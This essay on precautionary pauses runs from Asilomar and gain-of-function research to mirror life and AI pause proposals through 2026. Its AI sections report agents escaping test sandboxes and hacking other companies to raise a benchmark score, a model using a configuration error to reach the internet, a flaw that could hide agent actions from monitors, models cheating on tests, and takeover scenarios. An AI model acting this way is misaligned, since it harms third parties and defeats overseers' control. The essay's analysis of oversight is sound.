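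The guidelines burdened researchers more than the halt did. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to produce human insulin had to take its work to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because few places met the containment requirements. The experiment failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. Genentech, a new company in California, built its insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The strict rules didn't cover synthetic genes, so Genentech could work in an ordinary laboratory, and it produced human insulin first. The strict rules therefore seem to have delayed one team without preventing the outcome they were meant to control.

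### Prudent or needless?

James Watson, who signed the letter, later called the halt a mistake. Researchers have since done a vast number of these experiments, mostly under light rules, and none is known to have caused an epidemic. But nobody knew that in 1974, so the halt has to be judged by what people could reasonably have believed then.

Suppose an epidemic would have done 1,000 times as much harm as losing seven months of research, and the halt had a 50% chance of preventing it. The halt was worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic without it was above about 1 in 500. Few of the people at Asilomar could have confidently ruled out a chance that high. The halt also did little harm, since only a few laboratories could do the experiments and nobody yet depended on the products.

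The best argument that the halt to some recombinant DNA experiments was needless is that specialists in infectious disease already had some of the missing knowledge. They knew that a germ needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, so a single added gene was unlikely to make a harmless strain dangerous. The molecular biologists who called the halt knew much less about this, and few of the specialists were at Asilomar. If the molecular biologists had consulted the specialists properly in 1974, the halt might have been shorter and the first guidelines less strict.

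I think the halt was prudent but the guidelines were somewhat too cautious, at least by 1978. NIH relaxed them as evidence came in, which most regulators don't do. NIH was also lucky that scientists could test the main fear safely, on mice in a sealed laboratory.

Asilomar did little about deliberate misuse, and its organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting at about the same time as it was setting up a secret programme to make such weapons with genetic engineering. The voluntary halt by scientists who published their work had no effect on secret work like this.

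### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

By late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In nature the virus rarely passes between people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Supporters said the work would help them recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that somebody would copy the method.

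A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work so that governments and the public could discuss it. The board changed its mind in March, and both papers appeared in full that spring and summer. The pause lasted a year. By then the US government had written new rules for funding such studies, but nobody had learned much more about how dangerous they were.

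The next pause followed a series of accidents in 2014 unrelated to these experiments. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and the agency revealed that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox also turned up in a storage room on the NIH campus. Such mistakes at some of the country's best laboratories gave critics reason to doubt that others would always contain an altered flu virus. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected roughly 20 projects, though NIH soon let some continue.

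Scientists' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used accident records from American laboratories to estimate that one laboratory doing this work would start a pandemic once in 1,000 to 10,000 years on average. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had additional safeguards and that the expected rate was far below once in 33 billion years.

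The two estimates differ by a factor of several million, mainly because Fouchier multiplied the small chances that each of his safeguards would fail. This is valid only if the failures are independent and he overlooked nothing. Ord and colleagues' argument about colliders also applies here. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's calculation has a serious flaw, and that the true risk would then be 1 in 10,000 a year. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his figure.

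The government paid the company Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. Its report of about 1,000 pages compared the dangers of different kinds of experiment, but the company had too little data on human error to estimate how likely a pandemic was, so the main question behind the pause went unanswered. The pause ended in December 2017, after three years, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of individual projects. A committee would weigh the risks and benefits of any proposal likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic virus.

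By 2023 the committee had reviewed only a handful of projects. Such research may be rare, or funding agencies may have seldom referred it. The department kept the committee's membership and discussions secret, which made it hard to tell. In 2019 journalists found that the department had approved two flu projects without announcing it.

The Covid-19 pandemic then turned a specialist dispute into a political one, since many people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory. Its origin remains unsettled. In 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump replaced it the day before with an executive order on what it called "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order did three main things:

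- It ended federal funding for this research in China, Iran and other countries that the government considered to have inadequate oversight.
- It suspended the research in the United States when the government was paying for it, at least until officials had completed a new policy.
- It gave officials 120 days to write that policy, which was to include a ban on funding of up to five years for anyone who broke the rules.

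NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. Some microbiologists complained that the order's definition was so broad it covered routine work on diseases such as tuberculosis. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy.

A pause that lasts until officials finish a document has no real test for resuming work, because its length depends on how long they take, whatever scientists learn in the meantime. The 2014 pause had a similar weakness, since nobody said beforehand what finding would lead the government to end it. Both pauses covered only work with American public money, so private companies and laboratories funded by other governments could carry on.

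No known pandemic has come from the flu experiments, but so few laboratories have done them, for so few years, that this is weak evidence about a risk of 1 in 1,000. Nobody has made a good estimate of the harm the pauses did. Researchers said the pauses delayed work on animal models for testing MERS drugs. This is plausible, and is probably why NIH granted some of its exemptions.

### Mirror life

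Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can make small amounts of the opposite forms, but nobody has come close to making a mirror bacterium, which would be built from them throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, and the group concluded that they might barely notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would probably not attack it either. If it could find enough food outdoors, it might spread through soil and oceans and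 cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The first author, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped.

The group asked governments and funders not to support any attempt to create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence shows that they would be safe. It thought the technology was at least a decade away. It wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue. These molecules don't reproduce on their own, and they could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

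This proposal has some unusual advantages. Nobody has invested much in mirror bacteria or depends on them, and Randall expects precaution to require the least sacrifice at this stage. People would mainly lose the chance to use the bacteria to make medicines, and chemists can already make simpler mirror molecules without them. But the threat is hard to assess because mirror bacteria do not yet exist. Sceptics have asked whether a mirror bacterium could find enough to eat. The group's technical report of about 300 pages, published with the *Science* article, had already argued that it could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

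Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. None of this is binding. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, complained that the international community still had no plan to address the threat.

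Most scientists who have spoken publicly agree that nobody should create a living mirror bacterium in the near future. They disagree about how early research leading towards one should stop. The argument is largely about a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Chemists could use it to produce long mirror proteins that are now very expensive or impossible to make, but building it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to creating a mirror cell.

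A ban on only the final step, making a living cell, would leave all the useful research alone, but anyone who decided to break it would have little left to do. If that step takes a year and other scientists have a 20% chance each year of noticing a secret project, they would probably miss it. If the ban instead began five years short of a living cell, they would have about a 67% chance of noticing in time. However, the earlier ban would also prevent the development of medicines that might have saved lives.

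A rule based on researchers' intentions avoids some of that loss but is hard to enforce, since two laboratories can do identical experiments and describe their goals differently. A reasonable compromise might be to allow work on mirror molecules for now and require a new decision before anyone builds the mirror protein-making machinery. Meanwhile, scientists could test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces. If the cells responded strongly, the case for restricting research at an early stage would be much weaker.

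### What made restraint easier

Four conditions seem to matter across these cases:

| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Dangerous pathogens | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheap substitutes** | For most uses | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Other research methods, but scientists dispute how good they are | Chemically made molecules, for now |
| **Few actors** | A small number of producers | A few dozen laboratories in 1974 | Many laboratories in many countries | Very few so far |
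| **Visible violations** | Mostly, through air samples | Only if someone published or talked | Only if someone published or talked | Perhaps only at a late stage |
| **A real research programme** | Permanent panels and monitoring | Tests on mice, mostly after the halt | A long risk assessment with little new data | Just beginning |

Substitutes for CFCs probably made the largest difference to the ozone treaty. A company that can sell a replacement may gain from a ban, particularly if its competitors can't make one. DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes, which may help explain why it changed its position so quickly. Flu researchers had no equivalent, because although they could study weakened viruses or isolated proteins, Fouchier and others said these couldn't show what they wanted to find out, which was whether a complete virus would spread.

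A small group can agree quickly and put pressure on anyone who refuses. Berg and his colleagues knew many of the scientists who could do the experiments they wanted to stop. This gets harder as a technology gets cheaper. Ten years later, thousands of laboratories were using recombinant DNA, and a voluntary halt would have been very unlikely to hold.

Violations were easiest to detect for CFCs because emissions leave a trace in the air that anyone can sample, while an experiment in a sealed room does not. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a type of DNA carrier before NIH had certified it, and outsiders learned of it only months later. No harm resulted, but the same delay with a more dangerous organism could be fatal.

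Research was useful when its results could change the rules. Ozone scientists reported to governments that had already agreed to reconsider their cuts on a fixed schedule. The gradual cuts also kept companies looking for substitutes, so governments learned what a full ban would cost before they adopted one. The pathogen pauses came closer to stopping work before deciding what research needed to find out.

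Governments don't have to wait for good conditions. They can create some of them, for instance by paying for research into substitutes or building monitoring stations. When a threat is serious enough, a pause may be better than none even if some people evade it, and its supporters should expect that some will.

### How far four cases can go

Four cases can't show which condition matters most. If each of the four conditions is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most four of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, when few companies make a product, it is easier both to reach an agreement with them and to monitor them.

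These famous cases may not be representative, because people usually remember the attempts at restraint that either worked or caused a great argument. An attempt to restrain human embryo editing failed. At an international summit in 2015, scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with genetically edited embryos until many safety and ethical questions had been settled. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced the birth of edited twins. Two of the four conditions for restraint were largely in place, since few people could do such work at the time and there was already a safer way to avoid passing on the infection he was trying to prevent. Chinese courts later sent him to prison, which may have deterred others but came too late to protect the twins.

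The cases also differ in how much we can learn from their outcomes about whether restraint was needed. Ozone depletion was a real danger. The fears about recombinant DNA in the 1970s turned out to be mostly unfounded, while the dangers of altered flu viruses and mirror bacteria remain uncertain. When no disaster follows restraint, it can be hard to tell whether the restraint prevented one or the alarm was false.

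Even the ozone treaty depended partly on luck. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. He thought that if companies had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs in refrigerators, an ozone hole would have formed everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

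## Precautionary restraint in AI development, 2023 to 2026

Biologists could halt some recombinant DNA work in 1974 without losing much, because nobody yet depended on the products. Artificial intelligence, by contrast, is already a huge business. Fortune (2026) reported that when the developer Anthropic called for an option to pause in June 2026, it was valued at $965 billion and had just filed for a public share sale.

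The debate is mostly about *frontier* models, the most capable at any given time, which a few companies in the United States and China develop. Some people fear that criminals or governments will misuse these models, and others fear that the models will escape human control. Since 2023, people with these fears have proposed pauses, a prohibition and several kinds of mitigation, and in 2026 two leading companies briefly stopped some of their own work.

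### Calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. Tham (2026) points out in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?* that no laboratory stopped and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express, some AI ethics researchers opposed the letter because they thought it ignored how people were already misusing AI.

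Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't plan, deceive or attack computers in any serious way, so researchers would have had little to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the economists' point that waiting has no quasi-option value if nobody learns anything. But his argument considers only what AI researchers would have learned. Governments could have used the time to work out how to inspect each other's data centres, which didn't require dangerous models.

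In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and expected to take part if other leading developers also stopped and everyone could verify it. But it said that inspection regimes for earlier arms treaties had taken decades to build and that the world didn't have that long.

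Anthropic also wrote that, to be credible, a pause needs set conditions for starting and for ending, and someone to judge whether they have been met. It left all three open. Hahn objects in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that a pause without exit criteria only defers the problem. His objection would be decisive against an actual pause, but Anthropic was asking for the ability to pause, which it could reasonably want before the terms were settled. Still, inspectors can't design their checks until they know what they will be checking.

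In July, employees of the leading laboratories made a similar request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists senior executives among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

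In September Amodei went further and argued for slowing down immediately, because AI was speeding up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had broken into another company's computers. His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with China.

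Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training, so his plan is closer to mitigation than to a pause. He hopes the plan would gain a year or two before models become critically dangerous.

### Prohibition until conditions are met

Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably.

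*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, sets out a draft treaty to put such a ban into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used to train AI models. The draft forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is strict, since developers used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as those in self-driving cars.

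The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside a monitored building. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. That margin shrinks as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about nine days.

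For this reason the draft restricts some AI research as well as training. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, which would make the rule easier to enforce than most.

The treaty could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting its ban include reliable methods for *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), several years of success in solving alignment problems, and strong controls on misuse. These are more specific than the exit conditions in most pause proposals, but experts would still have to agree on what counts as success. Nobody can test alignment methods on a superintelligence without building one, so researchers would have to infer from weaker systems that the methods will work.

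### Safeguards while development continues

AI companies mostly rely on their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, commits the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A player in Tan's model of a race reasons similarly when it expects its rival to press ahead.

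Governments can set rules that companies can't drop. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and requires testing and monitoring for "high-risk" ones. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review.

| Proposal or rule | Trigger | What it restricts | When it ends |
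|---|---|---|---|
| **Open letter, 2023** (pause) | None; it was to start at once | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| **Anthropic, June 2026** (option to slow or pause) | Left open | Frontier development in several countries | Left open |
| **"Pacing the Frontier", July 2026** (preparation) | A slowdown becoming necessary | Nothing yet | Doesn't apply |
| **Amodei, September 2026** (mitigation) | Self-improving AI and the July break-in | How fast companies improve their models | No fixed date |
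| **Statement on Superintelligence, 2025** (prohibition) | None; it was to start at once | Developing superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| **Draft treaty** (prohibition) | Agreement between the US and China | Large training runs and related research | When alignment methods have a long record of success |
| **Company safety frameworks** (mitigation) | A model reaching a capability threshold | Work on that model without stronger safeguards | When the company judges its safeguards adequate |
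| **EU AI Act** (mitigation and some bans) | Mainly the intended use | Sale and use in the EU | No end date |

### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

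OpenAI gave a second reason in August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI also worked on securing its research systems, monitoring models' written reasoning and improving alignment. The pause in training its latest models lasted about two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

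In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

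OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time halting both the training and the internal use of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

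The September pause comes closest to *pause, study and reassess*. It had a clear trigger, and researchers could let agents try to escape and see whether they succeeded. Their findings changed what the company did next. The two pauses over altered flu viruses lasted far longer and produced less new evidence about the main danger.

The study covered only containment, however, and did not establish whether the models would misbehave again if they got out. OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing. Routes that are harder to exploit may still exist, and more capable models may find them.

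OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough to resume training. On 22 October, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

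An outside review can help a company estimate how many flaws it has missed. Suppose a company finds 20 flaws, and a separate team finds 10, of which 5 are already on the company's list. The company found half of the flaws the second team found, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws. That makes about 40 in total, 15 of which neither team has found. The company could not make this estimate without the second team, but the estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

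Ordinary risk management could justify pauses as short as these. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage would be $300 billion, an 11-day pause that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 1 in 300. But most of the damage would fall on other people. A company that expected to pay only a tenth of it would pause for its own sake only if the pause lowered the chance by more than 1 in 30. This is a good reason for someone else to set the conditions for resuming.

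### Is AI a collective, asymmetric and irreversible threat?

The danger from superintelligence would be collective. If somebody builds a system that can take control away from people, everyone is exposed, including people in countries that banned such systems. Less extreme failures could be collective too, because millions of people and companies rely on the same few models. Some insurers cite this shared reliance as a reason for excluding AI losses.

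Most of the harms people expect from AI are not strictly irreversible. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted wars and even attacks with new biological weapons. They single out systems capable enough to disempower people permanently, because no later government could correct that mistake. Such systems might kill everyone, either deliberately to stop people from building rivals or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

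They think this is plausible because developers don't write an AI system's goals into it. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers. Developers have not fully succeeded in stopping current models from cheating on tests and lying to users. The July break-in also fits this account. To get a better score, the agents attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack. The break-in shows that AI agents can pursue a goal by dangerous means, though a much more capable system would still have to escape every attempt to stop it before the harm became permanent.

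*Asymmetry* is the hardest of the three features to establish, because the possible gains are also enormous. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Extinction would still be worse than going without those cures, but in Jones's models, whether the gains justify the risk of extinction depends heavily on risk aversion and on how much AI prolongs life.

The argument is stronger for a delay, because a delay only postpones the benefits. Suppose that safe AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the current world total, and that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. A year's delay would then lead, on average, to 0.9 × 30 million, or 27 million, deaths that AI would have prevented. It would save more lives than that if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.34 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the 10% risk.

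| Initial chance of extinction | Reduction needed to justify a 1-year delay | Reduction needed to justify a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 points | 6.8 points |
| 1% | 0.37 points | Impossible |
| 0.1% | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the delay would cause more deaths than it could prevent, even if it removed the whole danger. The assumption that AI would immediately start saving 30 million lives a year makes these calculations more favourable to AI. They also include only people alive today. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept much longer delays, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

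Much therefore depends on the probability, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, from experts in building AI, not in forecasting it. They are a good reason to take the threat seriously, but a weak basis for choosing between a one-year pause and a 20-year one.

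Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power for dangers hundreds of times less likely. The comparison of dangers is fair, but a country without nuclear power can burn gas or build wind farms, while people with an incurable disease may have no alternative to new medicines that AI could help develop. The proposed treaty would permit some narrow medical AI, which could reduce this loss considerably, although nobody knows by how much.

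### Rivals who keep going

Many sceptics accept the danger but think a pause would fail because someone would break it. Anthropic admits that companies could hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Tham points out that even the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic offers as a model, collapsed in 2019 after years of mutual accusations. Hahn adds that arms control limited weapons and never paused physics research.

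Axios describes the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is true, each company would rather continue even when all the others have stopped. Yet Anthropic expects that it would stop if the others verifiably did, as a player would in a coordination game. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the incentives depend on inspections. A company can continue in secret and gain the lead if nobody inspects it. Good enough inspections would let the others notice and start again, so the company would gain little by cheating. Verification therefore matters more than goodwill, and the July statement was right to ask for it before a slowdown became urgent.

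Critics of a unilateral pause usually object that it would only change who is in front. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could stop for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. By these estimates, the United States could pause briefly to fix a security flaw without losing its lead, but it couldn't pause long enough to solve alignment unless the pause also bound China.

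Amodei wants to slow AI development while protecting the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and better protecting models from theft. These measures would let American companies slow down for longer, but they also give China a reason to see any proposed slowdown as an attempt to hold it back.

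In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), several former presidents and prime ministers and a number of AI researchers call it misleading to claim that competition rules out regulation. They are clearly right about ordinary harms, since a government can punish companies for misusing personal data whatever China does. But a national law to slow the development of superintelligence can slow only the companies it covers.

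### Doubts about runaway AI

Some critics think the danger itself is far-fetched. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful, autonomous system. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also covers scepticism about the warning.

Anthropic's own figures support both sides. By May 2026, its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. To test the separate skill of choosing what to research, the company took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model in April 2026 suggested a better step than the researcher had taken 64% of the time, compared with 51%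 for its best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A copy of Claude judged the answers, so these results need some caution.

Bottlenecks could also slow self-improvement. Anthropic mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes

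1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

times faster. When AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of about 8.5. However fast AI gets, the factor stays below 10 until it also takes over the remaining 10%.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI will become all-powerful overnight. It is less reassuring about control, because ten years of progress would then take about 14 months, and governments rarely pass and enforce a law in that time. According to the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the biggest question in the debate over pacing is now whether to limit the use of AI to build better AI.

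Sceptics also ask why Anthropic issued its warning days after filing for a share sale. Tham suggests that the warning also served as advertising for Claude, and that a pause would protect a company that already has one of the best models. Hahn adds that on the day Anthropic called for cooperation, the press reported that its engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use AI for offensive cyber operations. These are good reasons to keep the company from writing the rules, but they don't show that the warning is false, and the July break-in happened at one of Anthropic's competitors.

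### Would rules for specific uses be enough?

A more moderate objection is that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues that the EU's approach suits an older kind of AI system, whose risks officials could classify in advance. A language model can write poems, give medical advice or help plan a crime, so its maker can't list everything that might go wrong. AEI therefore prefers case-based rules for specific applications over general rules.

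Regulating AI by its use works well for many ordinary harms. A hospital that uses AI to read scans should meet medical standards, while a school that uses the same model to mark essays needs different rules. Regulators can also learn from mistakes in one field without slowing down the others.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released them for any use. Rules for specific uses of AI, such as medicine or education, couldn't have prevented that. If the worst danger comes from what a model does inside the laboratory, a regulator has to oversee training and testing as well.

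### Precaution and the "innovation principle"

Opponents of precaution in AI often propose an "innovation principle" instead. ITIF, a technology think tank, defined it in 2019 as the idea that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should make room for them and add safeguards where necessary. It warned that precaution would slow AI development, make AI worse and more expensive, and reduce economic growth and social benefits.

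ITIF was attacking the strong version of the precautionary principle. An official can accept both the weak version and the innovation principle. Followers of the weak version mustn't ignore a danger just because it is unproven, and followers of the innovation principle mustn't ignore a benefit just because it is still in the future. Both groups therefore have to count the full harm from false alarms and from missed warnings.

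People who agree to weigh all the consequences can still reach different conclusions, because they may disagree about how much worse a missed warning about AI would be than a needless restriction. ITIF starts from the premise that most innovations pose modest risks. This is true and useful for judging a new translation program, but it is little help in judging the rare technology that might be ruinous, because most innovations could pose modest risks even if a few were ruinous.

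### What governments have done

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all supported Amodei, so the leaders of several rival companies were more willing to slow down than the government that would have had to coordinate them.

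The same government had acted quickly in June, when it cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. The company took both models offline worldwide for a time. The order restricted who could use the models rather than how fast anyone could develop them, but it shows that a government can stop a release if it chooses to.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord includes a request that companies make sure their models don't hack into other systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord adds no legal requirements, although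 Trump called it morally binding.

The accord addresses some of the weaknesses in that year's pauses, because an outsider would check a company's safeguards. But each company works with its own auditor, and there is no common method of testing. The accord also names no one outside the companies who can halt a training run or decide when one may resume. It therefore improves the study part of a *pause, study and reassess* policy but leaves those decisions to the companies.

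China's response to Amodei's proposal was no warmer than Trump's. Alberto quotes a description of the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. Even so, after Trump met President Xi in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Washington called these a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios and The Express Tribune. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't commit either side to slow down.

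### The argument at the end of 2026

By late November, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that Congress build on this with a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

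Under that test, development continues until the developer loses confidence. The Wingspread group would have required the company to convince other people before continuing. Embedded evaluators narrow the gap between these approaches, because outsiders can at least see the evidence. In September, Amodei gave them the role of verifying, reporting and helping to assess, but no power to stop the work.

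Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he thought American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would therefore end when diplomats knew whether a deal was possible, which they could find out much sooner than scientists could solve alignment.

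Another critic, thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's basic strategy of competing at the frontier to set a good example. He thinks its example encourages rivals to race as well as to be careful, and that even its best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. Amodei accepts that a company at the frontier speeds up the whole field, but believes it also leads other companies to improve their safety practices, and that this has been worth it so far.
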